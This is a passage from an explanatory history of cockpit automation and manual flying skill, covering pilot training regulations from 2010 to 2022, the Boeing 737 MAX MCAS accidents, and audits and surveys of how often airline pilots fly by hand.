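Casner and colleagues found no significant link between mind wandering and errors in controlling the aircraft. However, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors without the FMS (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (0.76). The researchers inferred that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the automation works, and lose them if they "set it and forget it."

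That is plausible, and it would explain why pilots with similar careers differed so much. But with only 16 pilots and a measured correlation of 0.56, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 0.8. The pilots also classified their own thoughts, and only in the simulator, so nobody knows what they had been thinking about during years of airline flying. Causation could also run the other way, since a pilot who finds navigation difficult may be less inclined to follow along with it.

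Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots practise navigation and diagnosis more often, possibly on ordinary computers, or that airlines teach them to monitor more actively. They were unsure that the second was possible, because people find it hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

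## 2010 to 2022: rules and guidance on flying by hand

Regulators began acting before these measurements were available. The FAA had set up a committee on training rules in 2004 and published a proposal on 12 January 2009, a month before Colgan 3407 crashed near Buffalo. The crash led Congress to intervene, and over the next 12 years authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada, together with ICAO, produced both binding rules and advice. The binding rules concerned training, while on passenger flights regulators encouraged hand flying but did not require it.

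### The law of 2010 and the rule of 2013

In August 2010 the U.S. Congress, in *111th Congress Public Law 216*, ordered the FAA to make airlines train their pilots to avoid and recover from stalls and upsets. The law defined an upset as "an unusual aircraft attitude" and gave the FAA three years to issue a final rule. The section on stalls and upsets does not mention automation or hand flying.

The FAA published the rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, in November 2013, more than three months late. The rule is binding on airlines and took effect on 12 March 2014, but it gave them five years to comply with most of the training provisions. The new exercises therefore became compulsory in March 2019, ten years after the crash.

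The FAA's new training rule required hand flying to help prevent upsets. Pilots are less likely to recover an aircraft the further it has strayed from its intended path, so an expert committee advised the FAA to concentrate on prevention. Prevention requires good handling, and the FAA warned that continuous use of autopilots and autothrottles could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The FAA's older training lists already included departures and arrivals, but pilots could fly them on autopilot. The new rule requires pilots to practise them by hand as well.

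Automation played a smaller part in the FAA's estimate of the benefits. The agency identified 11 airline accidents between 1988 and 2009, with 601 deaths, that the rule's training might have prevented or made less severe. About two-thirds of the deaths came from two accidents that are not obvious cases of pilots losing their skills through use of the autopilot. On USAir 427, in 1994, the rudder's power unit failed and the rudder moved to its limit, most likely in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. On American 587, in 2001, the first officer's excessive rudder inputs tore off the tail fin.

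### What pilots do in the simulator

*Pilots*, the current text of the rule in the government's online regulations (eCFR), calls these exercises "extended envelope training". Pilots do them for each aircraft type in a full flight simulator, a replica cockpit on a moving platform.

| Exercise | What the pilot practises | Repeated within |
|---|---|---|
| Departure and arrival | Flying the routes out of and into an airport by hand, on instruments | 24 months |
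| Slow flight | Controlling the aircraft at low speed, just above the stall warning | 24 months |
| Unreliable airspeed | Flying by pitch and thrust when the speed readings are false | 24 months |
| Upset recovery | Returning to normal flight from a nose-high or nose-low attitude | 24 months |
| Full stall | Lowering the nose until the wings are flying again, with an instructor's guidance | 24 months |
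| Bounced landing | Regaining control after the aircraft skips off the runway | 36 months |

If the aircraft has a stick pusher, the device that the Colgan captain fought against, pilots must also experience it working.

Slow flight teaches pilots how an airliner responds when it is close to its minimum speed. Below a certain speed, drag increases as the aircraft slows, so it needs more thrust to stay level. If the pilot adds thrust late, the aircraft slows faster. The FAA's draft guidance had set the exercise at a speed low enough to trigger the stall warning but not to stall the aircraft. The pilots' union ALPA objected that flying with the warning sounding would teach pilots to ignore it. The FAA agreed and moved the exercise to a higher speed.

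The full stall raised a similar problem, because a pilot can reach one only by flying through the warnings that should prompt a recovery. The FAA had proposed to test pilots on full stalls, but it dropped the test after objections from ALPA and FlightSafety, a training company, and kept the exercise as a guided experience. Examiners still test whether pilots recover at the first sign of a stall. The recovery is the same in both cases and begins with immediately reducing the angle of attack. The FAA removed an earlier test standard's call for "minimal loss of altitude", which could encourage a pilot to hold the nose up when it needed to go down.

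The agency also dropped its planned test of upset recovery because so many variables affect a recovery that examiners would struggle to define success. Five manufacturers, including Airbus and Boeing, worked out a common recovery method. The exercises do not require extreme angles of pitch or bank.

Two years is a long gap between sessions, given how much procedure Mengelkoch's trainees forgot in four months. A session every 24 months can give pilots their first experience of a full stall in an airliner, but it is unlikely to keep their everyday handling precise. Pilots do get some other practice, because older rules already required a hand-flown take-off and approach with a failed engine. Captains also train or test on the first signs of a stall every six months, and first officers do so every 12.

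### Flying without a speed reading

The unreliable airspeed exercise recreates the start of the Air France 447 accident. Airlines write their own scenarios, and the following hypothetical session uses figures for an invented aircraft.

In a simulator, the aircraft is in level cruise at an indicated 275 knots, with its nose 2.5 degrees above the horizon. The instructor simulates blocked speed probes. The captain's airspeed display drops to 200 knots, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnect.

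1. The pilot flying takes the controls and keeps pitch and thrust close to where they were. Large corrections at this point would do more harm than the failure has.
2. The pilots switch off the flight director, because it may be computing its guidance from the false speed.
3. The pilot monitoring finds the page in the aircraft's handbook that gives pitch and thrust for the present weight and altitude, and reads out the values. The pilot flying sets them.
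4. The pilots compare the separate speed displays with each other and with the values from the handbook, to find out whether any display is still right.
5. If none is, they descend and land using a new pair of values for each stage, such as level flight with the flaps partly extended.

The method works because pitch and speed are linked in steady level flight. The wings have to carry the same weight at any speed, and their lift varies roughly with the square of the speed multiplied by the angle of attack, counted from the angle at which they produce no lift. Suppose that angle is −2 degrees. At 275 knots the wings are working at 4.5 degrees above it. At 200 knots they would need

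4.5 × (275 / 200)² ≈ 8.5 degrees,

which would put the nose 6.5 degrees above the horizon. If the nose is at 2.5 degrees and the altitude is steady, the aircraft cannot be flying at 200 knots.

The instructor can add the side effects that confused the Air France crew, such as false warnings. The FAA considered this an advantage of the exercise because an airspeed fault can disable other systems and leave pilots with varying amounts of automation.

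But pilots usually know in advance what hand-flown exercises will involve, and in Casner's experiment, those who had rehearsed instrument failures did no better than the rest. In its 2022 circular, the FAA acknowledged that many of these exercises are "well-known and repetitive" and may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggested adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, autothrust or a controller's guidance.

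### Why simulators had to change

A simulator calculates an aircraft's motion from a mathematical model of the forces on it. Engineers build that model largely from flight-test measurements. Beyond the critical angle of attack, the airflow separates from the wing, and the aircraft behaves very differently than it does when only approaching a stall. FlightSafety, ALPA and the families of the Colgan victims told the FAA that existing simulators lacked the data for a full stall.

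A simulator that models stalls inaccurately can teach pilots the wrong response. For example, a hypothetical wing has a lift coefficient (a measure of lift that leaves out speed and wing area) of 0.2 at an angle of attack of zero. The coefficient rises by 0.1 with each degree until the wing stalls at 15 degrees, and by 20 degrees it has fallen to 1.2. A model that continued the straight line would give 2.2 at 20 degrees, almost twice the correct figure. A pilot who pulled back in that simulator would gain lift, and would learn to pull back in a stall, as the Colgan captain did. Less crude simulators can also mislead. One that leaves out the tendency of one wing to drop, for instance, makes a stall seem easier to handle than it is.

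In its investigation of the American 587 crash, the NTSB found that an unrealistic exercise in the airline's simulator programme could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of how another aircraft's wake affects a plane. The exercise could also have led to control habits that would produce a very different response in the air than in the simulator.

In March 2016 the FAA therefore issued new technical standards for simulators, *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), which are also binding. Stalling an airliner to collect data can be dangerous, so engineers may fill gaps in the data with predictions and expert judgement. The agency also planned better displays at the instructor's station. One company had asked for a display showing when a simulator is operating outside the range supported by its data. The FAA's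 guidance in *AC 120-109A CHG 1* (2017) calls for considerable evaluation of a simulator before anyone uses it for full stalls.

The rule requires a Level C simulator, whose platform moves in six ways (three directions and three rotations). The FAA reported that more than 95% of the airliner simulators it had evaluated already met that level. If an aircraft type has no suitable simulator, as with some very old types, an airline can apply to train pilots another way for up to 12 months at a time. Two training companies argued that even the best simulators could not reproduce the stress of a real upset, and proposed using specially equipped aircraft or devices that sustain high g-forces. The FAA replied that it did not have enough information to judge these alternatives.

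### Advice on hand flying with passengers aboard

The simulator rule covered only training. For passenger flights, the FAA relied on safety alerts, which recommend actions to airlines but do not require them. The first, *Manual Flight Operations*, appeared in January 2013, eight months before the working group's report. It cited an analysis that found an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low.

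It also suggested doing so outside RVSM airspace, a band between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet where controllers keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Jets spend most of their cruise there, so outside a simulator, pilots who follow the advice will get little practice at high-altitude handling, which the Air France co-pilots had never trained for.

In April the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a similar advisory bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013). It reported that some airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged crews to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wanted each airline to write its conditions for hand flying into its manual and agree them with its national regulator.

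Four years later, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went considerably further, though it too was only advice. It recommended that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically, and potentially entire flights where practicable. It also recommended that airlines let pilots fly with different combinations of equipment, including without autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Only two of the 16 pilots in Casner's study had said they ever practised on raw data.

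The FAA advised against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. No study had established how much practice pilots need, so I think the FAA was right not to set a minimum. But without one, an airline can adopt the recommended policy while its pilots still fly by hand as little as before.

### ICAO, Europe and Canada

In 2012 ICAO held a series of meetings on loss of control with regulators and specialists. Its new provisions on upset prevention and recovery training (UPRT) became applicable on 13 November 2014. They call for training in an aeroplane for people working towards a commercial or multi-crew licence, and in a simulator for those qualifying as airline transport pilots or on a new aircraft type. Some of ICAO's provisions are standards, and others are recommendations or guidance. The standards bind governments, but a government that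 does not comply can notify ICAO of the difference.

Regulation 2018/1974 made upset prevention and recovery training (UPRT) a binding part of European Union pilot licensing law. Pierobon's *Training Highlights from ICAO A40* quotes EASA's description of the stages, which became applicable in December 2019. Student pilots get basic UPRT during their commercial, airline transport or multi-crew licence courses. An advanced course prepares them for the mental and physical effects of an upset, and further training covers how a particular class or type of aircraft behaves. European pilots therefore begin this training before they join an airline, while the American rule of 2013 applies once an airline is training them.

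Canada's national regulator, Transport Canada, told Pierobon that it had recently begun to require pilots to demonstrate competence in "hand-flying" during their annual proficiency checks. This gives pilots a direct reason to practise, but it does not oblige airlines to provide that practice on ordinary flights.

The American exercises and ICAO's standards did not match, and this was one reason for the 2019 paper on automation dependency by the United States, Canada and two other countries. They pointed out that many of the FAA's simulator exercises were missing from the international standards. Besides a study of the problem, they asked ICAO to:

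- identify the skills pilots need to manage the flight path by hand, and decide whether its standards should change
- examine whether licensing requirements prepare people to serve as co-pilots
- set up a panel on training and licensing to do this work

They also wanted countries that certify aircraft to work with manufacturers on training pilots to understand automation and to intervene when it goes wrong. The request was not binding. Pierobon reports that, according to the FAA, the idea of a panel had overwhelming support in the assembly's technical commission, and the next step was up to ICAO's council.

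### The circular of 2022

In November 2022, the FAA collected its advice in the circular *Flightpath Management*. The FAA states that the circular's contents "do not have the force and effect of law", but binding rules require airlines to teach several of the subjects it covers.

Its main idea is that airlines should write their policies about the flight path, meaning the aircraft's trajectory and energy, and treat automation as one set of tools for controlling it. If a controller changes the runway ten miles from the airport, a policy about automation specifies which level of it to use. Under a flight path policy, the crew first establishes where the aircraft is going, whether it is too high or too fast, and who is watching it. They can then reprogram the FMS, dial in a heading or fly by hand, whichever works best, or refuse the change.

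In its circular, the FAA argues that policies dealing only with automation can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the equipment, when it should stay with the pilots at all times. The captain was already legally responsible, but the FAA adds that both pilots should know the current and desired flight path and be able to fly it manually. It also asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand flying, with particular attention to long-haul crews that carry extra pilots, because some of those pilots seldom handle the controls.

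These ideas go back to the working group's 2013 report, which recommended replacing automation policies with flight path policies. In January 2014 the FAA set up a committee on airline training, and one of its workgroups developed the recommendation into detailed text. FAA's *Flight Path Management Philosophy, Policy, and Procedures*, which the committee submitted in 2016, is the source of much of the circular's language, including the statement that responsibility "remains with the pilots at all times".

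The FAA committee had found that some airlines gave crews detailed instructions on which systems to use, while others listed levels of automation and let crews choose among them. Vanderburgh and Continental had both taught pilots to move between levels. The committee thought this approach was too narrow, because managing a flight path also involves planning it and checking the result, whichever systems are on.

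This took six more years to become official guidance. The FAA released a draft advisory circular for comment in February 2022, according to an American ICAO paper, *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022). It published the final version nine years after the working group reported. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of its earlier bulletin, lists the circular among its references.

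### Practice without removing automation

| Date | Measure | Status | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | US law on stall and upset training | Binding on the FAA | Rule-making |
| January 2013 | First FAA safety alert | Advisory | Training and passenger flights |
| April 2013 | EASA bulletin | Advisory | Training and passenger flights |
| November 2013 | US training rule (compliance by March 2019) | Binding on airlines | Classroom and simulator |
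| November 2014 | ICAO provisions on UPRT | Partly binding on governments | Aeroplane and simulator training |
| March 2016 | US simulator standards | Binding | Simulators |
| May 2017 | Second FAA safety alert | Advisory | Training and passenger flights |
| By late 2019 | Canadian hand-flying requirement | Binding on pilots | Annual checks |
| December 2019 | EU requirements on UPRT | Binding | Licence and aircraft-type courses |
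| November 2022 | FAA circular on flightpath management | Advisory | Training and passenger flights |

Pilots would regain some practice if airlines followed all the advice, but none of these measures took a device out of the cockpit or reduced what it could do. The FAA called automatic systems useful tools in the same alert that warned against using them continuously. Both the FAA and EASA wanted crews to keep using them when workload was high or a procedure required precise flying. Transport Canada's suggestions for aircraft design, which Pierobon also reports, included more reliable automatic systems with better backups.

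Even that limited aim requires pilots to deliberately accept less precise flying with passengers aboard. In Casner's simulator, pilots flying on raw data missed about one in ten assigned speeds, altitudes or courses. Hand flying also takes up the flying pilot's attention and gives the other pilot more work. Airlines that require the autopilot can reasonably argue that pilots should not train on flights with paying passengers.

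Regulators responded by restricting when pilots practise flying by hand. The FAA tells crews to consider the weather, terrain, time of day, traffic, any faults in the aircraft, their own fatigue and experience, and how demanding the controller's instructions are. The captain decides case by case. The FAA discourages blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night or always doing so in clear daylight, because they replace the captain's judgement. If conditions worsen, the crew can switch the autopilot back on.

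These conditions should keep the added risk small, but they also limit what pilots can learn. Pilots will practise on quiet days with everything working, but Bainbridge pointed out that when they really have to take over, something has often already gone wrong. Flying by hand on scheduled flights can maintain a pilot's control skills and instrument scan, but pilots have to practise handling failures in the simulator.

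Regulators also asked airlines to check whether the balance was right. In a recommendation published by the FAA, the training committee called for each airline to formally assess the risks of hand flying in regular service. The EASA bulletin proposed flight data monitoring, in which an airline routinely analyses recorded flights for deviations from set limits. If deviations became larger or more frequent after pilots began flying more by hand, the airline could adjust its policy. Monitoring would measure the risks of practice fairly well, but the benefit is much harder to measure because the emergencies that practice prepares pilots for are so rare that a single airline might go decades without one.

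## 2018 to 2020: the Boeing 737 MAX and a system pilots were not told about

While regulators were encouraging airline pilots to fly more by hand, Boeing was adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the new 737 MAX. MCAS worked only during manual flight and trimmed the nose down at high angles of attack. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

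### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings, and Boeing found that these tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. Certification rules do not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, and MCAS was part of Boeing's solution. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like the older model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

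MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that pilots trim with thumb switches on the control wheel. It activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. Once the angle fell, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. If a pilot used the thumb switches, MCAS stopped and reset. Five seconds later, if the measured angle was still too high, it started again with its full range of movement.

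If the sensor was working correctly, this cycle would soon end, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. But a faulty sensor could keep indicating a high angle whatever the aircraft did. MCAS used only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight and did not compare its readings with the other's.

Pilots of earlier 737s could rely on pulling back on the control column to interrupt nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to trim the nose down even when the pilot was pulling back.

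### More authority, same paperwork

Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016, it raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The stabiliser can move 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so a single activation could use about 60% of that range, up from about 14%. If nobody corrected the first activation, a second would move the stabiliser to the end of its range. MCAS moved the stabiliser about 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took roughly nine seconds.

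Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, one that might add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. It kept that rating after raising the limit. A rating of "hazardous", the next category up, would have required a detailed analysis of the faults that could cause a false activation. KNKT thought that analysis would have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

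Certification rules allow a hazardous failure no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. KNKT estimated from a single failure that the MAX's sensors had failed about once in a million hours. Boeing's longer record for the 737 covers more than 240 million hours and includes 25 stick shaker activations around take-off, or about one in 10 million hours, mostly from sensor faults. The possible effect of a failure is therefore a stronger argument against using one sensor than the failure rate.

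Boeing's simulator tests did not reproduce that failure. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not feed in a false angle of attack, so the test pilots had no stick shaker or conflicting speed readings to deal with. KNKT reports in one passage that Boeing tested the 2.5-degree limit in the simulator and rated the result minor, but concludes in its analysis that the tests never reached that limit. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single activation because they assumed that pilots would trim each one out.

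Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger limit and updated one system description, but it did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. Also in March 2016, Boeing began proposing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the older 737. It reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed.

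### The three-second assumption

The "major" rating depended on how pilots would respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would notice unwanted trim and respond within three seconds, first by pulling back on the control column and then by trimming until they no longer had to pull. It also assumed that if the trim kept running, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure. In that procedure, pilots move two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor, then trim with a hand wheel.

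Three seconds is a reasonable time for a pilot to notice the nose dropping and pull back, but a much less reasonable time to work out why it is dropping. MCAS also behaved differently from an ordinary runaway, in which the stabiliser moves continuously. It stopped after a few seconds, or when pilots used the thumb switches, and then started again.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX that had been in service for about two months. The replacement was used and read about 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, had most likely miscalibrated it during a repair. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the results. Some of the photographs he later gave investigators showed a different aircraft.

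On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the aircraft had the same fault that would bring it down the next day. The stick shaker started at lift-off, and MCAS began trimming the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps. The captain determined that his own instruments were wrong. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. After 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations, the captain used the cutout switches. He flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still going. Afterwards he reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes but not the stick shaker or the runaway trim.

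The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta on Flight 610 with 189 people aboard. The stick shaker started again, and once the flaps were up, MCAS ran for about ten seconds. The captain pulled back in less than two seconds but did not use the thumb switches until MCAS had stopped. The crew then extended the flaps for about two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and retracted them again without any recorded discussion.

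MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The captain countered it each time, usually trimming for about as long as MCAS had run, or longer. Meanwhile the first officer read out the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which had taken him about a minute to find while the flaps were still extended. The checklist could hardly have solved the problem, because one step required a steady, trimmed aircraft and treated a speed reading as unreliable only if it differed by more than 20 knots, while theirs differed by about 15. A controller also gave the pilots eight heading changes. They had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency.

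The captain then handed over control without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. On the 737's trim scale, 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down. The captain had mostly kept the setting above 5.

| Local time | Who or what moved the trim | Setting afterwards | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | MCAS, nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
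| 6:31:15 | MCAS for 3 seconds, then first officer for 1 | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:19 | First officer for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:36 | First officer for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

In less than a minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. He pulled with up to 103 pounds of force, above the 75-pound limit that certification rules set for brief efforts. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing everyone aboard.

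### Ethiopian Airlines 302

In November 2018 the FAA ordered new instructions for MAX pilots, warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. Crews were to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the stabiliser trim switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* points out that regulators required airlines to pass on these instructions but did not require formal training.

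Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people aboard. According to the preliminary findings summarised in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59.2 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The stick shaker started. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose-down for nine seconds.

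The captain trimmed back only part of this. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them, as instructed. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches, leaving only the hand wheel to correct the trim. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the growing speed added to the load on the stabiliser.

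About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing everyone aboard. This crew had identified the prescribed remedy but used it before returning the aircraft to trim.

### Where the investigators differed

KNKT listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610 without ranking them, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the missing information about MCAS, the faulty repair, the incomplete report from the previous flight, and the crew's handling and communication. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate the day KNKT released its findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

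KNKT also criticised a missing alert. Boeing had meant every MAX to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software did so only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered this before the accident, decided it was not a safety problem, and scheduled a correction for 2020. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped the mechanics in Jakarta find the faulty sensor.

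The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put most of the blame on Boeing and the FAA. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) cites faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Business Jet Traveler reported that the staff also blamed production pressure.

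The sharpest dispute was over the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. They attributed the false reading to electrical problems, but the NTSB concluded that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. The NTSB also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

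The NTSB told Ethiopian investigators that "appropriate crew management of the event", using existing procedures, would have let the pilots recover. When the investigators left the NTSB's comments out of their final report, the NTSB (2022) published them itself. Key.Aero reported that the French agency BEA also questioned the Ethiopian report's findings.

The NTSB's position is compatible with its earlier criticism of Boeing. In 2019 it had found that none of the three crews who faced a false activation responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB's chairman stressed at the time that it was not analysing the accident pilots' actions. A crew could have saved either aircraft, as the Denpasar crew saved theirs with a third pilot's help. But the three flights are enough to show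 that Boeing could not safely count on crews to respond immediately and correctly.

### Why hand-flying skill was not enough

The first officer's manual flying mattered at the end of Lion Air 610. Instructors had noted his difficulty with manual flight, and he trimmed far less than the captain had. More practice might have helped him keep control of the aircraft for longer.

The captain kept the aircraft flying by repeatedly trimming against MCAS, but this also made the fault less obvious to the first officer. The autopilot had similarly masked a problem before China Airlines 006 rolled over. KNKT could not determine whether the captain realised how much he was trimming. Experience on older 737s could mislead a pilot, because pulling back on the control column no longer stopped nose-down trim.

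The crews mainly needed to know that a system could keep trimming against them, and that extending the flaps or moving the cutout switches would stop it. Boeing had intended its soft limits to let pilots overrule the aircraft. The cutout switches also let MAX pilots do this, but the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed.

### What changed before the MAX returned

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false high angle, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the control column. The first change alone would probably have prevented both accidents, because the sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other.

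The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 but required pilots to train in a simulator first. Boeing had originally sold the MAX partly on the promise that 737 pilots would not need simulator training. The training covered MCAS, runaway trim, the hand wheel, and false angle-of-attack readings with the alerts they trigger.

These measures went further than the previous decade's manual-flying rules because they reduced what an automatic system could do as well as giving pilots more training. But Boeing kept MCAS because the MAX still needed it to meet the certification rules.

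In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed the wider problem of manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. For significant design changes, it called for safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times and consider how a failure would affect the whole aircraft. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and the manuals must explain how it works and what to do if it fails. The Act also required the FAA to teach its staff more about human factors.

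Realistic response times are still difficult to determine. The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about them, and noted that a joint FAA-industry study had already found the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002. The Act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need alerting systems that help crews decide what to deal with first. In December 2022 Congress lifted that deadline for aircraft already awaiting approval, including two further versions of the MAX, and required other safety improvements to the MAX instead.

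## 2015 to 2026: whether daily flying changed

In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let their pilots fly more by hand. Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in its audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA still did not know whether they were doing so. Two senior members of Congress had requested the audit because of accidents such as Asiana 214.

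### The audit of 2016

Between March 2014 and November 2015 the auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, and the FAA offices that supervised them. They read 19 simulator training plans and interviewed managers at all nine airlines and pilots at eight. The nine ranged from United to small charter companies, so the auditors' counts do not reliably show how common each practice was.

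Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automated systems 90% of the time, but said that no industry-wide analysis confirmed this. If applied to every flight, the estimate implies a plausible 12 minutes of hand flying on a two-hour flight but an implausible hour on a ten-hour flight. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed their own data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot.

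Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them told crews to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This resembles the FAA's advice to practise when workload is low. But the airline's managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in low-threat environments, so a pilot could follow the policy for years and get almost no practice.

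Simulator sessions did not necessarily make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial training programmes specified how long pilots should spend flying by hand, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted checks for the FAA said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, because doing so lowers their risk of making a mistake. Only five of the 19 training plans specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it except by listening for call-outs, although the 2013 working group had already found that crews who made every call-out still became confused about modes.

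The FAA was also reducing pilots' opportunities to practice flying by hand. It had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automation to follow precise routes, and seven of the country's ten busiest airports significantly increased their use of such arrivals between 2010 and 2013.

The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots in monitoring, and develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed to describe the duties of the pilot monitoring by January 2017, but rejected measures as a basis for training. It accepted the recommendation on manual flying and said its 2013 training rule already addressed the issue. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's new exercises would be enough, and left both recommendations open. They had a good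 point, because airlines did not yet have to comply with most of the rule and nobody could have observed its effects.

### What pilots said in 2019

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, asked pilots directly in a 2019 survey. It sent 42 questions to more than 8,000 people and received 5,650 replies, though many respondents skipped the later questions. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) is best known for the finding that only 36% of pilots worked under a policy that allowed and supported manual flying without limitations. The regional differences are more informative:

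| Region | Pilots who answered | Policy without limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,584 | 57% |
| North America | 222 | 55% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 697 | 38% |
| Africa | 195 | 38% |
| North Asia | 111 | 31% |
| Asia-Pacific | 1,020 | 29% |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 67 | 25% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1,346 | 13% |

A quarter of the respondents were based in the Middle East and North Africa and only 4% in North America, so the 36% figure depends heavily on who replied. It also does not mean that the other 64% could not fly by hand. IATA noted that nearly every airline has some limits, and 58% of the pilots who described their company's policy said it encouraged manual flying when weather, traffic and workload allowed. About 31% said they were supposed to engage the autopilot as soon as possible after take-off and disconnect it as late as possible. Pilots could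 choose more than one answer.

Of 3,113 pilots who answered, 53% said they flew no approaches with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off. Of a similar number, 44% said they flew none with both the autopilot and autothrottle off. The answers about the autopilot alone are harder to interpret. About 19% said they never flew an approach with it off and 16% said they always did, although most airline pilots land by hand. Some may have counted flying the last thousand feet by hand as a manual approach, while others did not.

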